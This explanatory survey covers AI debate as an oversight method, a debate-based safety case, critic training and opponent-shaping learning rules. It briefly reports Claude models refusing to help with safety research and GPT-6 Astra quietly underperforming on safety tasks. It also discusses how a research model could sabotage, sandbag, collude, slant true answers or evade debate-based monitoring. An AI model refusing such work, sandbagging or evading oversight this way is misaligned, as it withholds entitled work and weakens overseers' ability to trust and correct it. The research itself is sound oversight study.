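In debates on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, more capable judges did better, while more capable debaters were no better at misleading them. Two other datasets gave similar results, and on a fourth neither side's ability mattered much. Engels and colleagues found this promising because, in a game where models hid malicious code, the attackers gained more from extra ability than the guards, whose role was like the judge's. However, a more capable judge may do better on TruthfulQA simply because it already knows more of the answers.

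The researchers then calculated what would happen if trusted models supervised slightly stronger ones, which in turn supervised stronger ones still. Every step has to succeed, so five steps with a 90% chance each would all succeed only 59% of the time. Smaller steps make each contest easier but add more chances to fail. With the best number of steps and a total gap of 400 rating points, the estimated success rate was 51.7% for debate and between 9% and 14% for the three other games. These rates fell further for stronger systems. Debate's result is much less impressive than it looks beside the other games, because a judge who chose between two answers by tossing a coin would be right half the time.

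A single measure of the gap also leaves out differences that matter in particular tasks. In Elasky and colleagues' study, Qwen3.5-122B's solve rate on programming problems was 8.5 percentage points higher than its judge's, and gpt-oss-120B's was 8.7 points higher than its own judge's, but debate helped only Qwen's judge. The critic's advantage over the judge at recognising wrong answers predicted the results better than its advantage at solving problems. Developers can measure this advantage before they use debate, but only on questions with known answers.

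Several results suggest that the gap between judge and debaters can be too small or too large. Kenton and colleagues found in 2024 that debate did not help a judge as strong as the debaters, or one that was far weaker. Carro and colleagues saw a similar pattern among their model judges, possibly because Claude Sonnet 4 was too close to the debaters in ability and Gemma too far behind. Their human judges, however, improved even though they were presumably the furthest behind. None of these experiments involves debaters far beyond human ability, and Kenton and colleagues caution in their 2026 work that such a gap could cause different kinds of failure from those seen with two similar models.

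### Claims the judge may never understand

If the gap between the debaters and the judge is large enough, the judge may lack the concepts needed to follow the argument. Debate then depends on assumptions that experiments with short stories and puzzles barely test. One is that the claim breaks down into parts a person can check in a reasonable time. A dispute about how childhood diet affects health at seventy may depend on evidence that takes decades to collect. Defenders of debate reply that the judge only has to find one side more plausible at the end of a single line of dispute, without verifying every part. That makes the judge's task manageable, but "more plausible" is a lower standard than the theorems use, and it leaves more room for bias.

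The judge must also be capable of following the argument in principle. Some people think that anyone above a certain level of competence can follow any argument broken into small enough steps, even without grasping it as a whole, but Bowman was less sure. If the simplest argument for the right answer is too complex for any person, the form of debate he was testing does not work. The original 2018 proposal was meant to handle such cases by examining one branch of the argument, but he thought it had unsolved theoretical problems. His group also built a harder set of questions in biology, physics and chemistry. Scientists from other fields did poorly on them even after searching the web for half an hour or more, so a judge would have to rely on the debaters.

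Other assumptions concern the judge's motives. A judge might want to finish quickly, avoid looking ignorant, or favour a conclusion that suits their politics or income. In AI safety, the developer can choose judges who care about the result and pay them for accuracy, using a scoring rule like Michael and colleagues'. This works better against laziness and bad faith than against biases that judges do not know they have. Bowman worried that on some kinds of question people might keep making the same mistake however often someone corrects them.

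A simple falsehood can also be easier to explain than a complicated truth. For example, many people wrongly think that summer comes when the Earth is closest to the Sun. The correct explanation involves the tilt of the Earth's axis and takes longer, and every extra step gives a dishonest opponent something else to attack. But the honest debater may need only one good objection to refute the falsehood, and can give the full explanation later. In this case, it can point out that Australia has summer in December, when Europe has winter, which couldn't happen if the Earth's distance from the Sun caused the seasons.

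This defence works only if the judge keeps listening. If both debaters know that an accepted theory is wrong, the dishonest one can easily argue within it, while the honest one has to show the judge a series of problems before offering an alternative, so a judge who stops early rewards the dishonest debater. Michael and colleagues found that 25% of the debates their judges got wrong had ended after a single round, before either side could answer the other. They suggest requiring at least one more round after the opening statements and whenever the judge changes their mind.

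Much of the disagreement is about the original claim that it is harder to lie than to refute a lie. The QuALITY experiments support this claim for questions that can be settled by quoting the text. In Carro and colleagues' experiment, Gemma's accuracy as a judge collapsed even though it started with mostly correct answers, which shows that the claim can fail badly when the judge is weak.

### What a correct verdict leaves open

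A judge who always reaches the right verdict may still adopt other beliefs that a debater wanted to plant. Holland and colleagues distinguish a debater's task, winning the debate, from any further aim it pursues through what it says. In their example, the question is whether a bridge is unsafe, and it is. A debater might also want to suggest that neglected maintenance caused the damage, and it can win with true evidence that also points to neglect. The judge correctly decides that the bridge is unsafe, but also forms an impression of who is to blame, which nobody has debated.

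Guarantees of honesty do not prevent this, because a debater can usually win honestly in more than one way. The debater can choose which truths to mention, how to frame them and what order to put them in. Holland and colleagues measure this freedom by how much the transcript reveals about the undebated matter, beyond what the question itself reveals. They do not measure whether a judge notices or believes the information, so their result concerns the opportunity for influence and not its effect on people.

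Doubly-efficient debate has a provable trade-off between how much a debater's slant conveys about another matter and how likely the debater is to win. A slight slant hardly affects the debater's chance of winning, but its effect on the transcript can build up over many rounds. A strong slant conveys more but makes a successful challenge more likely. With a slant between these extremes, the debater can convey a substantial amount while still winning almost as often as it would without one.

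As a partial remedy, Holland and colleagues let the opponent object to a consistent lean across a series of recent statements, even if each statement is accurate enough. A steady lean shows up over a long series because random errors tend to cancel out. Detecting a lean half as large takes a series about four times as long. The debaters do no extra work in each round, but the judge has more statements to check, which takes some of the human time that debate is supposed to save. The guarantee covers only the kind of slant they studied, so a transcript that passes the check could still favour one side of an undebated question in some other way.

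## What debate offers without its full guarantees

Suppose debate training makes a model's answers correct 99% of the time. Whether that is good enough depends on how much harm the other 1% can do. In *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025) describe how a developer could argue that such a model is safe for one job. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe in a given setting. Theirs is a sketch because much of the evidence does not exist yet, and they say the argument is not strong with current techniques. Other researchers have dropped the claims about equilibrium and use one model to find mistakes in another's work. This has improved results on some tasks, mostly ones where somebody could check the answers.

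### A research assistant that might sabotage research

In the sketch, an AI company uses a model internally for AI research, including alignment. The model is slightly better than people at this work. The danger is that it sabotages the research, for instance by reporting false results.

The company runs two copies. One gives advice but can't run code, and the company logs and monitors its conversations. The other works in a datacentre with no outside connection. Developers send it a question that would take people one or two weeks to answer. It works for perhaps 12 hours and sends back a kind of research paper, and the developers then reset the datacentre. They don't ask either copy about value judgements, where human judges are more likely to be biased.

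The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), where Buhl and her co-authors worked, has tested four frontier models for this kind of sabotage. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues gave the models the role of coding assistant in an AI lab and found no confirmed case, although two Claude models often refused to help with safety research. OpenAI later reported that GPT-6 Astra had quietly done worse work on some safety tasks, which is closer to what the sketch is meant to prevent.

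### From debate training to a bounded error rate

The argument has four main claims.

1. Training has brought both debaters close to the best strategies in the game.
2. When both play that well, the model is wrong in at most a small fraction of cases.
3. Continued training stops this fraction from rising much while the company uses the model.
4. At that error rate, the model cannot cause an unacceptable outcome.

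Buhl and colleagues define honesty as giving correct answers, so an innocent mistake counts towards the error rate just as a lie does. This makes a rate of 1% hard to reach on difficult questions. In the 2026 experiment by Kenton and colleagues, even the model trained on the correct answers got more than a fifth of new mathematics problems wrong. Most of those errors probably came from the difficulty of the problems rather than deceit, but all of them would count under this definition.

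For the first claim, a developer can check that the debaters' rewards have levelled off, but the debaters may still have missed much better strategies that they never tried in training. Buhl and colleagues think the most likely reason would be exploration hacking, though they call this "mostly a hunch". They want an exploration guarantee, meaning evidence that the model is not passing up large rewards. One possible test is to freeze Alice and keep training Bob. If Alice had been relying on Bob's silence about some flaw, her reward should fall once he learns to point it out. The test is less convincing if Bob is a copy of Alice, because he might keep holding back. Nobody yet knows how to get a reliable guarantee.

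The second claim is hard to establish because nobody can check the model's answers directly. Buhl and colleagues therefore imagine a process that writes out every possible argument and counterargument and has a judge consider every branch, though running it would take far too much computation. They argue that debate gives almost the same answers as this process, and that the process itself is usually right.

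The first half of that argument requires a protocol that defeats obfuscated arguments. Prover-estimator debate, which the team had not yet published at the time, now has a proof for stable arguments, but the proof requires very precise play. The second half of the argument depends on three further assumptions.

- Step-by-step argument has to lead to the truth. Some research judgement comes from long experience and is hard to defend in steps, so the model could not establish those conclusions. A worse problem is that a debater could use the same term in different senses in two subclaims. A judge who sees only one of them would not notice. Cross-examination can catch this trick, but prover-estimator debate cannot.
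- The judges must not make large systematic errors, and the AI model that stands in for them during training must copy their judgement faithfully. Buhl and colleagues expect random errors to average out. The later finding by Lechner and colleagues that a few false verdicts can cause many wrong answers makes this less certain, though it describes a worst case.
- The arguments must be stable, and Buhl and colleagues had no evidence to offer for this.

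The third claim depends on online training, which continues while the model is in use. The company uses debate to assess every answer and every action in the datacentre, and regularly retrains the model on the results. Finished papers get a stricter check, in which a version of the model trained for the purpose debates each paper several times. The developers use a paper only if it passes every time.

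### What "low stakes" means in numbers

The fourth claim relies on an idea from Paul Christiano's *Low-Stakes Alignment* (2021). A setting is low-stakes if no small group of decisions matters much, so people care only about the model's average behaviour over a long period. If a model makes 10,000 decisions and each can lose at most one unit, an error rate of 1% loses at most about 100 units, which is easily acceptable if the work is worth several thousand.

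A 1% error rate is too high if a single error is ruinous. If errors are independent, the chance of making 100 decisions without an error is about 37%. For 1,000 decisions, it is about 1 in 23,000.

Low stakes also make it easier to deal with change. When a model meets a new kind of question, it may do badly for a while, but the company can collect examples and retrain it before the losses become serious. Let ρ be the most that one decision can lose, k the number of decisions the model makes before retraining catches up, and T the total number of decisions. With a perfect reward signal, Christiano aims for a total loss that grows no faster than ρk√T. Buhl and colleagues add a second term for the errors that remain after debate training:

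ρk√T + ρεT,

where ε is the error rate. The table uses ρ = 1, k = 10 and ε = 1%, and leaves out constant factors.

| Decisions | Loss while adapting | Loss from remaining errors |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1,000 | 100 |
| 1,000,000 | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| 100,000,000 | 100,000 | 1,000,000 |

The loss per decision from adapting shrinks as the number of decisions grows, but the loss from remaining errors stays at 1%. Over a long period, the judge's accuracy therefore matters more than the speed of retraining. Mathematicians have proved the √T bound for convex problems, where the loss is bowl-shaped, but not for neural networks, though Christiano expects something similar to hold in practice.

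To turn this into a safety argument, Buhl and colleagues assume that every error is as harmful as a hostile model could make it. The developer then estimates how many bad actions successful sabotage would require, and shows that the model cannot take that many in one run. Suppose a run has 200 actions and sabotage requires ten bad ones. At an error rate of 1%, the model makes two errors per run on average. If the errors are independent, only about one run in 25,000 will contain ten or more.

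However, a hostile model would concentrate its errors in a few runs. It could behave perfectly in four runs out of five and take ten bad actions in the fifth, and its error rate would still be 1%. Even at a rate of 0.01%, it could take ten bad actions in one run in 500. The argument therefore needs a limit on errors within each run as well as a low average.

Buhl and colleagues list other ways the claim could fail. Online training might make the model more capable, so that it needs fewer bad actions to cause harm. The model might find a way to coordinate across runs despite the resets. It might also mislead people over a long period without writing anything false. Christiano thinks low-stakes settings can still do harm, because even if every big change happens slowly, things could get worse through thousands of small steps that nobody understands.

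### When one mistake is enough

The third and fourth claims both fail if one mistake can be catastrophic. Retraining after the mistake would be too late, and a model might behave well in training but act differently when it matters. Buhl and colleagues have two main ideas for these settings, but say they are far from confident in either.

One approach is to apply something like online training to the actions a model is considering before it takes any. The model would generate many candidates, which should reduce the expected loss but would not remove the risk. Another is to look for contexts in which the model would behave badly. Developers may need such methods anyway to detect exploration hacking, and could use them to create training examples that resemble real use. Buhl and colleagues also think judges plausibly make fewer errors on the most serious matters, which would make the remaining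 errors less harmful.

Readers raised several objections when UK AISI posted the sketch on an online forum. One argued that fully solving exploration hacking would be almost as hard as alignment. If a model secretly knew a password, for example, training would almost never find it by chance, so a full guarantee would require getting the model to reveal anything it knows that people could verify. The same reader expected debaters to keep improving with more training, so there would be no clear sign that they were good enough. Another expected superhuman debaters to end up in a "manipulation tug-of-war on the judge".

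One of Buhl's co-authors replied that the low-stakes claim was the weakest part of the sketch. The model might persuade staff to change the set-up, or interfere with its own online training. The co-author still thought other safeguards could handle these problems for a time, while debate caught subtler sabotage.

A third reader worried about questions unlike anything the judges had considered before, especially philosophical ones. The reply compared people's theories to Newtonian physics, which is wrong at very high speeds but reliable within a known range. Debaters might be able to show that a question lies outside the range where those theories work, even if they cannot teach the judge a better one. The system would then decline to answer.

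### Correct answers that still mislead

In *Unexploitable search*, the AISI team soon returned to one of the sketch's gaps, which is that a model might give only good answers but choose among them to serve a hidden aim. For example, it might give sound advice about which experiments to run but never mention what the researchers have overlooked. Holland and colleagues later proved that debaters can have this kind of freedom even when the verdict is correct.

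The team proposes another game as a remedy, in which Bob secretly chooses a test for something bad and Alice then produces an answer. If the test does not flag her answer, she wins. If it does, Bob wins only if he can produce a similar, equally good answer that the test does not flag. Because Alice does not know Bob's test, she has to vary her answers, which makes it harder to pursue any one hidden aim. In the simplest analysis, however, the game guarantees only that half of her answers are good. A reader objected that the game could make a well-behaved Alice worse, because Bob could choose tests that flag good answers and push her towards bad ones.

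Three of the sketch's four authors later set out a broader problem in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026). The paper argues that AI systems doing alignment research could produce a dangerously misleading safety case without intending to sabotage it. Much alignment research involves judgements people tend to get wrong, such as what a test on a small model shows about a larger one. If developers train a model to win human approval, the errors that remain will be those people are least likely to notice.

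Combining many results creates further errors, even if each result is sound. Suppose a developer begins with even odds that a new model is safe, and ten studies each double those odds. If the studies are independent, the odds become 1,024 to 1, and the chance that the model is unsafe is about 0.1%. If all ten rest on the same assumption and together provide only as much evidence as one study, the odds are 2 to 1 and that chance is 33%.

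Bowkis and colleagues doubt that current debate protocols can handle this, because the protocols assume that combining the subclaims is straightforward. Prover-estimator debate partly addresses the problem, since Bob gives a probability for every combination of answers, but only for the few subclaims at each step. A safety case might draw on hundreds of papers that depend on one another in ways nobody has noticed.

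The low-stakes claim is weaker because, although one run in the datacentre may matter little, the company may use many runs to decide whether its next model is safe to release. It might discover a mistake only after the release. Automated researchers can already help with some alignment problems, but the ten covered in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026) were all measurable with public benchmarks or auditing tools. The results may not carry over to research that is harder to supervise.

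Debate could still strengthen a safety case that also rests on other evidence. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) compares how different alignment methods might fail. Of the methods that need few extra resources, only debate is not especially vulnerable to deceptive alignment, in which a model behaves well in training to protect its own aims. Debate is vulnerable to collusion, and nobody has established that it works in practice. But two imperfect methods are more useful together if they tend to fail in different circumstances.

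### Criticism without an equilibrium

A critic can be useful even if nobody can predict its equilibrium strategy, because checking an alleged mistake is often easier than finding one. Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) used this difference in *DeepSeekMath-V2* to train a model to write mathematical proofs in ordinary language. They collected 17,503 competition problems and had mathematicians score a sample of AI-written proofs as 1 if complete, 0.5 if they had minor errors, and 0 if fatally flawed.

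They then trained a verifier to list the problems in a proof and predict its score. Apart from a check on the format, its reward was

1 − |s′ − s|,

where s is the mathematicians' score and s′ is the verifier's. This left a loophole, because a verifier could earn full marks by giving a flawed proof the right score and inventing the reasons. Shao and colleagues therefore trained a second model, the meta-verifier, to judge whether the alleged errors existed and justified the score. Experts provided examples for this task too. With the meta-verifier's verdict in the reward, the average quality of the verifier's analyses rose from 0.85 to 0.96, and its scores remained as accurate as before. These quality figures came from the meta-verifier itself, so they are weaker evidence than a new expert review would have been.

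The model that wrote the proofs also had to assess its own work. The proof determined 76% of its reward and the assessment 24%. If it wrote a worthless proof and called it perfect, it got nothing, but if it accurately explained what was wrong, it could still get 0.24. Bob had no such incentive in the debates run by Kenton and colleagues, because he lost if he admitted that Alice was right. Lechner and colleagues recommend more research on debaters that cooperate, and Shao and colleagues' verifier is close to one, since it is rewarded for accuracy instead of winning. But the developers could reward accuracy only because mathematicians had supplied the scores.

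As the proofs improved, their errors became harder to find, and scoring the proofs by hand took longer. Shao and colleagues gradually replaced the experts with repeated checks by the verifier and meta-verifier, and the last two rounds of training used no human scores. Experts then assessed the final proofs. The model solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. It scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam competition for undergraduates, where the best human score was 90.

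For the hardest problems, the system looked for a proof that passed 64 separate checks. If each check has a 5% chance of finding a given flaw, and the checks are independent, at least one of the 64 will find it about 96% of the time. More checks do not help if they all miss the same kind of flaw, so the expert reviews at the beginning and end were important even though the model did most of the checking in between.

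### Other critics and their outside checks

The loophole in the verifier's reward is a general problem in training critics. *Towards Better RL Training Data Utilization via Second-Order Rollout* (2026) points out that a critic that guesses whether an answer is right will be correct half the time, so training often rewards worthless criticism. One remedy is to have a model revise its answer several times using the criticism, and to reward the critic based on how many revisions are correct. This measures whether the criticism helps, but it requires problems with known answers.

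Kenton and colleagues, who rewarded debaters without using known answers, also tested a weaker version of their judge, with its hidden reasoning turned off and its response limited to fewer than fifty words. Adding a critic, Bob, helped, and letting Alice reply to him helped more. With her reply, accuracy came close to what the normal judge had achieved with a critic alone. Alice's solutions improved in these runs even though Bob invented quotations and she answered with capital letters and accusations.

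In machine-learning research, the outside check on an idea is an experiment, which can be slow and expensive. *Verify Less, Evolve More* (2026) reports on critics that judge research ideas so that fewer need testing. On deep-learning tasks, a 35-billion-parameter model's score rose from 40.4 to 41.9 when experiments checked every idea during training, and to 44.5 when training included a critic. On tasks about trustworthy learning, neither method made much difference. In a separate test, a critic supplied all the rewards without any experiments, and the model still learned something useful, most clearly on a graph-generation task.

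Some tasks, such as open-ended writing, have no experiment or answer key for checking the result. In *Co-Evolving Actor-Conditioned Critics for Non-Verifiable Generation* (2026), a judge rewards the critic if it identifies a real weakness, the writing model acts on the criticism, and the intended aspect of the text improves. The last two conditions discourage vague or useless complaints. But the judge decides whether all three conditions are met, so if it mistakes a change of style for an improvement, the critic will learn to ask for that change and the writing model will learn to make it.

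### How good the critic has to be

How rational the critic needs to be depends on how the developer will use the criticism. If the developer only wants to catch some of a finished model's mistakes, the critic can help without a good strategy or even a consistent goal, provided it finds some real errors and the judge can tell them from invented ones, as in the pairs of models where Elasky and colleagues found that debate helped.

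Training is more demanding, because the model can learn to make errors that a fixed critic misses. Shao and colleagues avoided this by retraining their verifier as the proofs improved. The critic has to keep up with the model, but the two don't have to reach an equilibrium. But it is hard to know whether the critic is keeping up without an outside check.

The safety case needs much more, because it relies on the absence of a successful objection as evidence that an answer is correct. Suppose that 10% of a model's papers contain a serious flaw, and that a critic finds 90% of the flaws and never raises a false alarm. If the flaws are ordinary mistakes, only about 1.1% of the papers that pass will be flawed. If the model has learned which flaws the critic misses and makes only those, every flawed paper will pass, and 10% of the papers that pass will still be flawed.

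## Opponent-shaping rules and what they assume about the other learner

A shaping agent must predict how another agent will respond to its behaviour in order to steer what that agent learns. LOLA, Foerster and colleagues' rule, bases its predictions on a detailed model of the other player. Later rules relax parts of that model but usually add another requirement.

### How LOLA works

Let θ₁ and θ₂ be the parameters of the two players, the numbers that determine how each behaves, such as the weights of a neural network. Let V₁(θ₁, θ₂) and V₂(θ₁, θ₂) be their expected total rewards. A naive learner tries to raise V₁ with θ₂ held fixed, whereas LOLA maximises the agent's reward after the opponent's next learning step:

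V₁(θ₁, θ₂ + α∇₂V₂(θ₁, θ₂)).

Here ∇₂V₂ is the gradient of V₂ with respect to θ₂, which is the direction in which the opponent can raise its own reward fastest, and α is the size of its step. If the step is small, the expression is approximately

V₁ + α(∇₂V₁ · ∇₂V₂).

The product in brackets is positive if the change the opponent is about to make for its own benefit also benefits the agent, and negative if it harms the agent. To find its own best direction, the agent takes the gradient with respect to θ₁, which has three terms:

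∇₁V₁ + α(∇₁∇₂V₂)∇₂V₁ + α(∇₁∇₂V₁)∇₂V₂.

The first term is the naive learner's update. The second, the shaping term, multiplies the effect of the agent's behaviour on the opponent's next step by the effect of that step on the agent's reward. The third term reflects how the agent's behaviour changes what a given step by the opponent is worth to the agent. Foerster and colleagues left this term out to focus on shaping, and later researchers put it back.

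### Why the extra term favours reciprocity

A small version of the iterated prisoner's dilemma, with the payoffs from the earlier table, illustrates the shaping term. Carol uses LOLA and Dave is a naive learner. Dave cooperates with probability q in every round. Carol cooperates with probability a if Dave cooperated in the previous round, and with probability b if he defected. All three probabilities start at one half.

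On average Carol cooperates in a fraction p = qa + (1 − q)b of the rounds. The slope of Dave's average payoff with respect to q is

−(1 + p) + (4 − q)(a − b).

The first part is what Dave loses by cooperating, which is the same as in a single round. The second is what he gains because Carol responds to his cooperation. At the start a equals b, so she does not respond, the slope is −1.5, and Dave learns to defect. If Carol played tit-for-tat (a = 1 and b = 0), the slope would be 3 − 2q, which is always positive, and he would learn to cooperate.

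A naive Carol ignores this. Raising either a or b lowers her payoff by 0.75 per unit, so she lowers both and ends up defecting. With LOLA, she also counts the effect on Dave's next step. Raising a increases his slope by 3 per unit, and each extra unit of cooperation from him raises her payoff by 3.5, so the shaping term for a is 3 × 3.5 × α, or 10.5α. Raising b reduces his slope by 4 per unit, so the shaping term for b is −4 × 3.5 × α, or −14α.

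| Carol's probability of cooperating | Naive term | Shaping term | Total if α = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| After Dave cooperates (a) | −0.75 | +10.5α | +0.30 |
| After Dave defects (b) | −0.75 | −14α | −2.15 |

Carol now cooperates more after cooperation and less after defection, moving towards tit-for-tat. The result depends on how big a step she expects Dave to take. With α = 0.05, the total for a is −0.225, so she starts by lowering both probabilities, as a naive learner would. *COLA* reports a similar pattern in its iterated prisoner's dilemma experiments, where LOLA and all the other rules tested ended in mutual defection when the assumed step size was only 0.03.

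### What LOLA needs to know

LOLA's forecast is right only if the opponent takes a single small gradient step, the opponent is a naive learner, and the agent knows the opponent's parameters and rewards. The agent also has to guess the size of the step. *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* (2025) also notes that LOLA accounts only for the immediate effect on the opponent's learning and relies on second derivatives, which are hard to estimate accurately.

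In simple repeated games, a computer can calculate these derivatives exactly. In more complex games, it has to estimate them from sampled play. In Foerster and colleagues' experiments with the iterated prisoner's dilemma, using estimates reduced the rate at which pairs of LOLA agents played tit-for-tat from 81% to 66%, even though each update used 4,000 parallel episodes.

Foerster and colleagues also tested LOLA agents that could not see the opponent's parameters. They used the Coin Game, in which a red and a blue agent collect coins on a small grid. An agent gets a point for any coin, but if it takes a coin of the other agent's colour, the other agent loses two points. Naive learners took coins regardless of colour. LOLA agents that knew each other's parameters took their own colour about 80% of the time. When each agent had to estimate the other's parameters from its actions, the figure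 fell to about 60%. These estimates could never be exact, because many different sets of neural network parameters produce the same behaviour.

### When both players try to shape each other

When two LOLA agents play each other, each wrongly models the other as a naive learner, but this mistake isn't always harmful. In matching pennies, where naive learners spiral away from the equilibrium, Foerster and colleagues found that LOLA agents reached it about 99% of the time. The researchers suggest that a LOLA agent avoids exploiting an imbalance in its opponent's play because doing so would leave it open to exploitation after the opponent's next learning step.

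In other games the mistake leaves both players worse off. Letcher, Foerster and colleagues (2018), in *Stable Opponent Shaping in Differentiable Games*, describe two riders facing opposite ways on a tandem bicycle, who pedal with forces x and y. Each wants to minimise a loss:

L₁ = (x + y)² − 2x and L₂ = (x + y)² − 2y.

Both riders prefer pedalling forwards, but they both lose if the two forces fail to cancel out. Naive learners settle where x + y = 1, and their average loss is zero. A LOLA rider expects a naive partner to ease off if she pushes harder, so she pushes harder. Her partner does the same, and neither eases off as expected. They settle where

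x + y = (1 − 2α)/(1 − 4α),

which is 4/3 for α = 0.1. The average loss is then 4/9. Letcher and colleagues call this behaviour "arrogant".

They first considered an older rule, LookAhead, which predicts the opponent's next step but ignores the agent's influence on it. LookAhead keeps the first and third terms of the formula above and drops the second. It handles the tandem game well but mostly defects in the iterated prisoner's dilemma, because nothing in the rule makes it reciprocate.

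Letcher and colleagues' rule, Stable Opponent Shaping (SOS), multiplies the shaping term by a number between 0 and 1, which it recalculates at every step. SOS reduces the shaping term when it would push too strongly against LookAhead's direction. It also fades shaping out as the players approach a point where none of them could gain from a small change. Letcher and colleagues prove that players who start near a stable point of this kind converge to it if the steps are small enough. In their experiments, SOS brought the average loss in the tandem game down to zero and still learned tit-for-tat about as well as LOLA. However, each SOS agent still models the other as a naive learner.

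Another possible solution is to model the opponent as a LOLA agent, which is called second-order LOLA. A third-order agent models its opponent as second-order, and so on. Foerster and colleagues found no benefit from second-order LOLA in the iterated prisoner's dilemma. Two ordinary LOLA agents averaged −1.04 per round, but when one of them switched to second-order LOLA, they averaged −1.14 and −1.17. The predictions can also fail to converge as the order rises. In the tandem game with α = 1, starting from x + y = 1, a naive learner takes a step of 0, LOLA 4, second-order LOLA 12 and third-order LOLA 28.

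*COLA* (short for "consistent LOLA") avoids this regress. It trains two neural networks to produce the players' learning steps, and requires each step to be the correct gradient step given the other. The players' models of each other are then consistent, and the method needs no derivatives above second order. With large assumed steps, COLA learned a noisy form of reciprocity in the iterated prisoner's dilemma, with total payoffs close to the best possible. It was also the only rule tested that consistently reached an even split in a bargaining game.

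*COLA* proves that consistent agents can still show LOLA's arrogance in the tandem game, although researchers had suspected that inconsistency caused it. Letcher and colleagues' analysis suggests why. A shaping agent plans as though its opponent will respond immediately, but both agents choose their steps at the same time, so neither can respond to the other's new behaviour until the following step. In effect, both players try to lead in a Stackelberg game, where only one can commit first.

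### The same behaviour with different parameters

The direction of LOLA's update also depends on which parameters the designer uses to describe an agent's behaviour. In the example above, Carol's parameters were a and b. Without changing the game or the players, the designer could describe the same behaviour with b and the difference r = a − b. With α = 0.1 and a learning rate of 1, LOLA would then raise r by 0.30 and lower b by 1.85. Since a = b + r, Carol's probability of cooperating after cooperation would fall by 1.55 instead of rising by 0.30.

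In *Proximal Learning With Opponent-Learning Awareness*, Zhao, Grosse and colleagues (2022) found that LOLA no longer learned tit-for-tat when they made a similar change to how a simple strategy was parameterised. With neural networks, it often ended in permanent defection. The problem is worse when the agent has to estimate the opponent's parameters, because two models that fit the opponent's behaviour equally well can lead to different updates.

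Their rule, POLA, measures the size of a learning step by how much the agent's behaviour changes, not by how much its parameters do. The agent looks for the policy that maximises

(its reward after the opponent's response) − c · (the change in its own behaviour),

where c sets the strength of the penalty. It assumes that the opponent chooses its response in the same way, with a penalty of its own. Two agents that behave identically then make identical updates, provided that each maximisation has a single solution. Finding the exact maximum is usually too expensive, so Zhao and colleagues approximate it with repeated gradient steps. Their approximations learned reciprocity more reliably than LOLA in several games, even when the agents had to estimate each other's behaviour. The agent still has to know the opponent's rewards, and it still models the opponent as a learner that isn't trying to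 shape anyone.

### Learning to shape by watching others learn

Instead of writing a model of the opponent into the learning rule, designers can let the agent find out by experience how others learn. *Model-Free Opponent Shaping* (2022) treats shaping as a larger game, or meta-game, played across many episodes of the original one. In each round of the meta-game:

1. The shaper observes the players' current policies.
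2. It chooses the policy it will use in the next episode.
3. The players play the episode, and the shaper's reward is what it earns there.
4. The opponent learns from the episode, which changes the policies for the next round.

In M-FOS, the shaper's total reward covers the opponent's whole course of learning, so a sacrifice in one episode can be worthwhile if it raises the shaper's reward many episodes later. Standard reinforcement learning can train the shaper without second derivatives or a formula for the opponent's learning. According to *Analysing the Sample Complexity of Opponent Shaping* (2024), the shaper can observe either the players' parameters or a record of past play, if the record reveals enough about their policies.

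M-FOS needs much more experience than LOLA because each training example is an entire period of learning by an opponent, which must then start again from scratch. In *Discovering Update Rules for Opponent Shaping in General-Sum Games* (Lee, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a version of M-FOS trained on about 2.8 million such periods for the iterated prisoner's dilemma alone. Restarting an opponent is easy in a simulation, but an agent that meets people or companies can't erase what they have learned.

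SHAPER, from *Scaling Opponent Shaping to High Dimensional Games* (2023), simplifies M-FOS for larger games with longer episodes. It relies on two kinds of memory, which *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* calls history and context. History is what has happened in the current episode, which an agent needs to play a strategy such as tit-for-tat. Context is what has happened across episodes, which reveals how the opponent is learning. SHAPER tracks both with a single recurrent network, a neural network with a memory. In use, it needs only its own experience, as does COALA-PG, a related method.

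These methods don't assume a particular learning rule, but what the shaper learns depends on which opponents it trained with. *Analysing the Sample Complexity of Opponent Shaping* notes that M-FOS commonly learns to exploit naive learners if it trains with them, but learns to reciprocate if it trains with another M-FOS agent. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) describes the result of training two M-FOS agents together as an equilibrium similar to tit-for-tat.

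Lee and colleagues found signs of this in Chicken, where two drivers head towards each other. Each gets 3 if both swerve and 0 if neither does. If only one swerves, that driver gets 1 and the other gets 4. SHAPER and M-FOS agents that had trained only against naive learners tended to drive straight. This works if the other driver swerves, but these two methods scored lowest of all when each played a copy of itself.

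Lee and colleagues' method, DUOS, learns an update rule instead of a policy. During training, a neural network learns to adjust an agent's policy in matches against copies of itself, naive learners, and players that almost always take the same action. The designers then freeze the network. After each match, it takes both players' actions and its agent's rewards as input and outputs a change to the agent's policy. In the iterated prisoner's dilemma, two DUOS agents that began with random policies cooperated in 93.4% of rounds overall and 99.8% by the end.

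The methods were compared in a tournament of four simple games, each scored from 0 (worst) to 1 (best).

| Method | Average score | Information about the opponent during the tournament |
|---|---|---|
| DUOS | 0.85 | Its actions |
| LOLA with an estimated opponent | 0.64 | Its actions and payoffs |
| SHAPER | 0.64 | Past play |
| M-FOS | 0.56 | Its policy |
| Naive learner | 0.41 | Its policy |

M-FOS had access to its opponents' policies, but DUOS scored higher without it, so more information about the opponent did not guarantee a better score. This ranking depends on which methods took part. DUOS was less successful in the Coin Game, where the rule it discovered was almost identical to ordinary reinforcement learning and showed no sign of shaping. Lee and colleagues think this was because they allowed the rule only to rescale ordinary learning steps in that game.

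### Advantage Alignment

Duque, Aghajohari and colleagues (2024), in *Advantage Alignment Algorithms*, keep an explicit model of the opponent but use one that describes how it chooses actions, not how its parameters change. They build on an earlier method called LOQA. The opponent is assumed to choose by a softmax over its values, so that

probability of action b ∝ exp(β · Q₂(b)),

where Q₂(b) is the total reward the opponent can expect after action b. The number β sets how strongly it favours better actions. If two actions are worth 2 and 1, it picks the better one 73% of the time with β = 1 and 99% of the time with β = 5. Duque and colleagues also assume that the opponent is learning to maximise its own reward, so if the values of its actions change, its behaviour will follow.

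The agent can influence those values, because the reward the opponent gets from an action depends partly on how the agent behaves afterwards. The derivation uses an action's advantage, which is how much better the action turned out than the average outcome expected in that situation. Let A₁ and A₂ be the advantages for the agent and the opponent.

1. If round k went well for the agent (A₁ was positive), the agent wants the opponent to be more likely to repeat what it did then.
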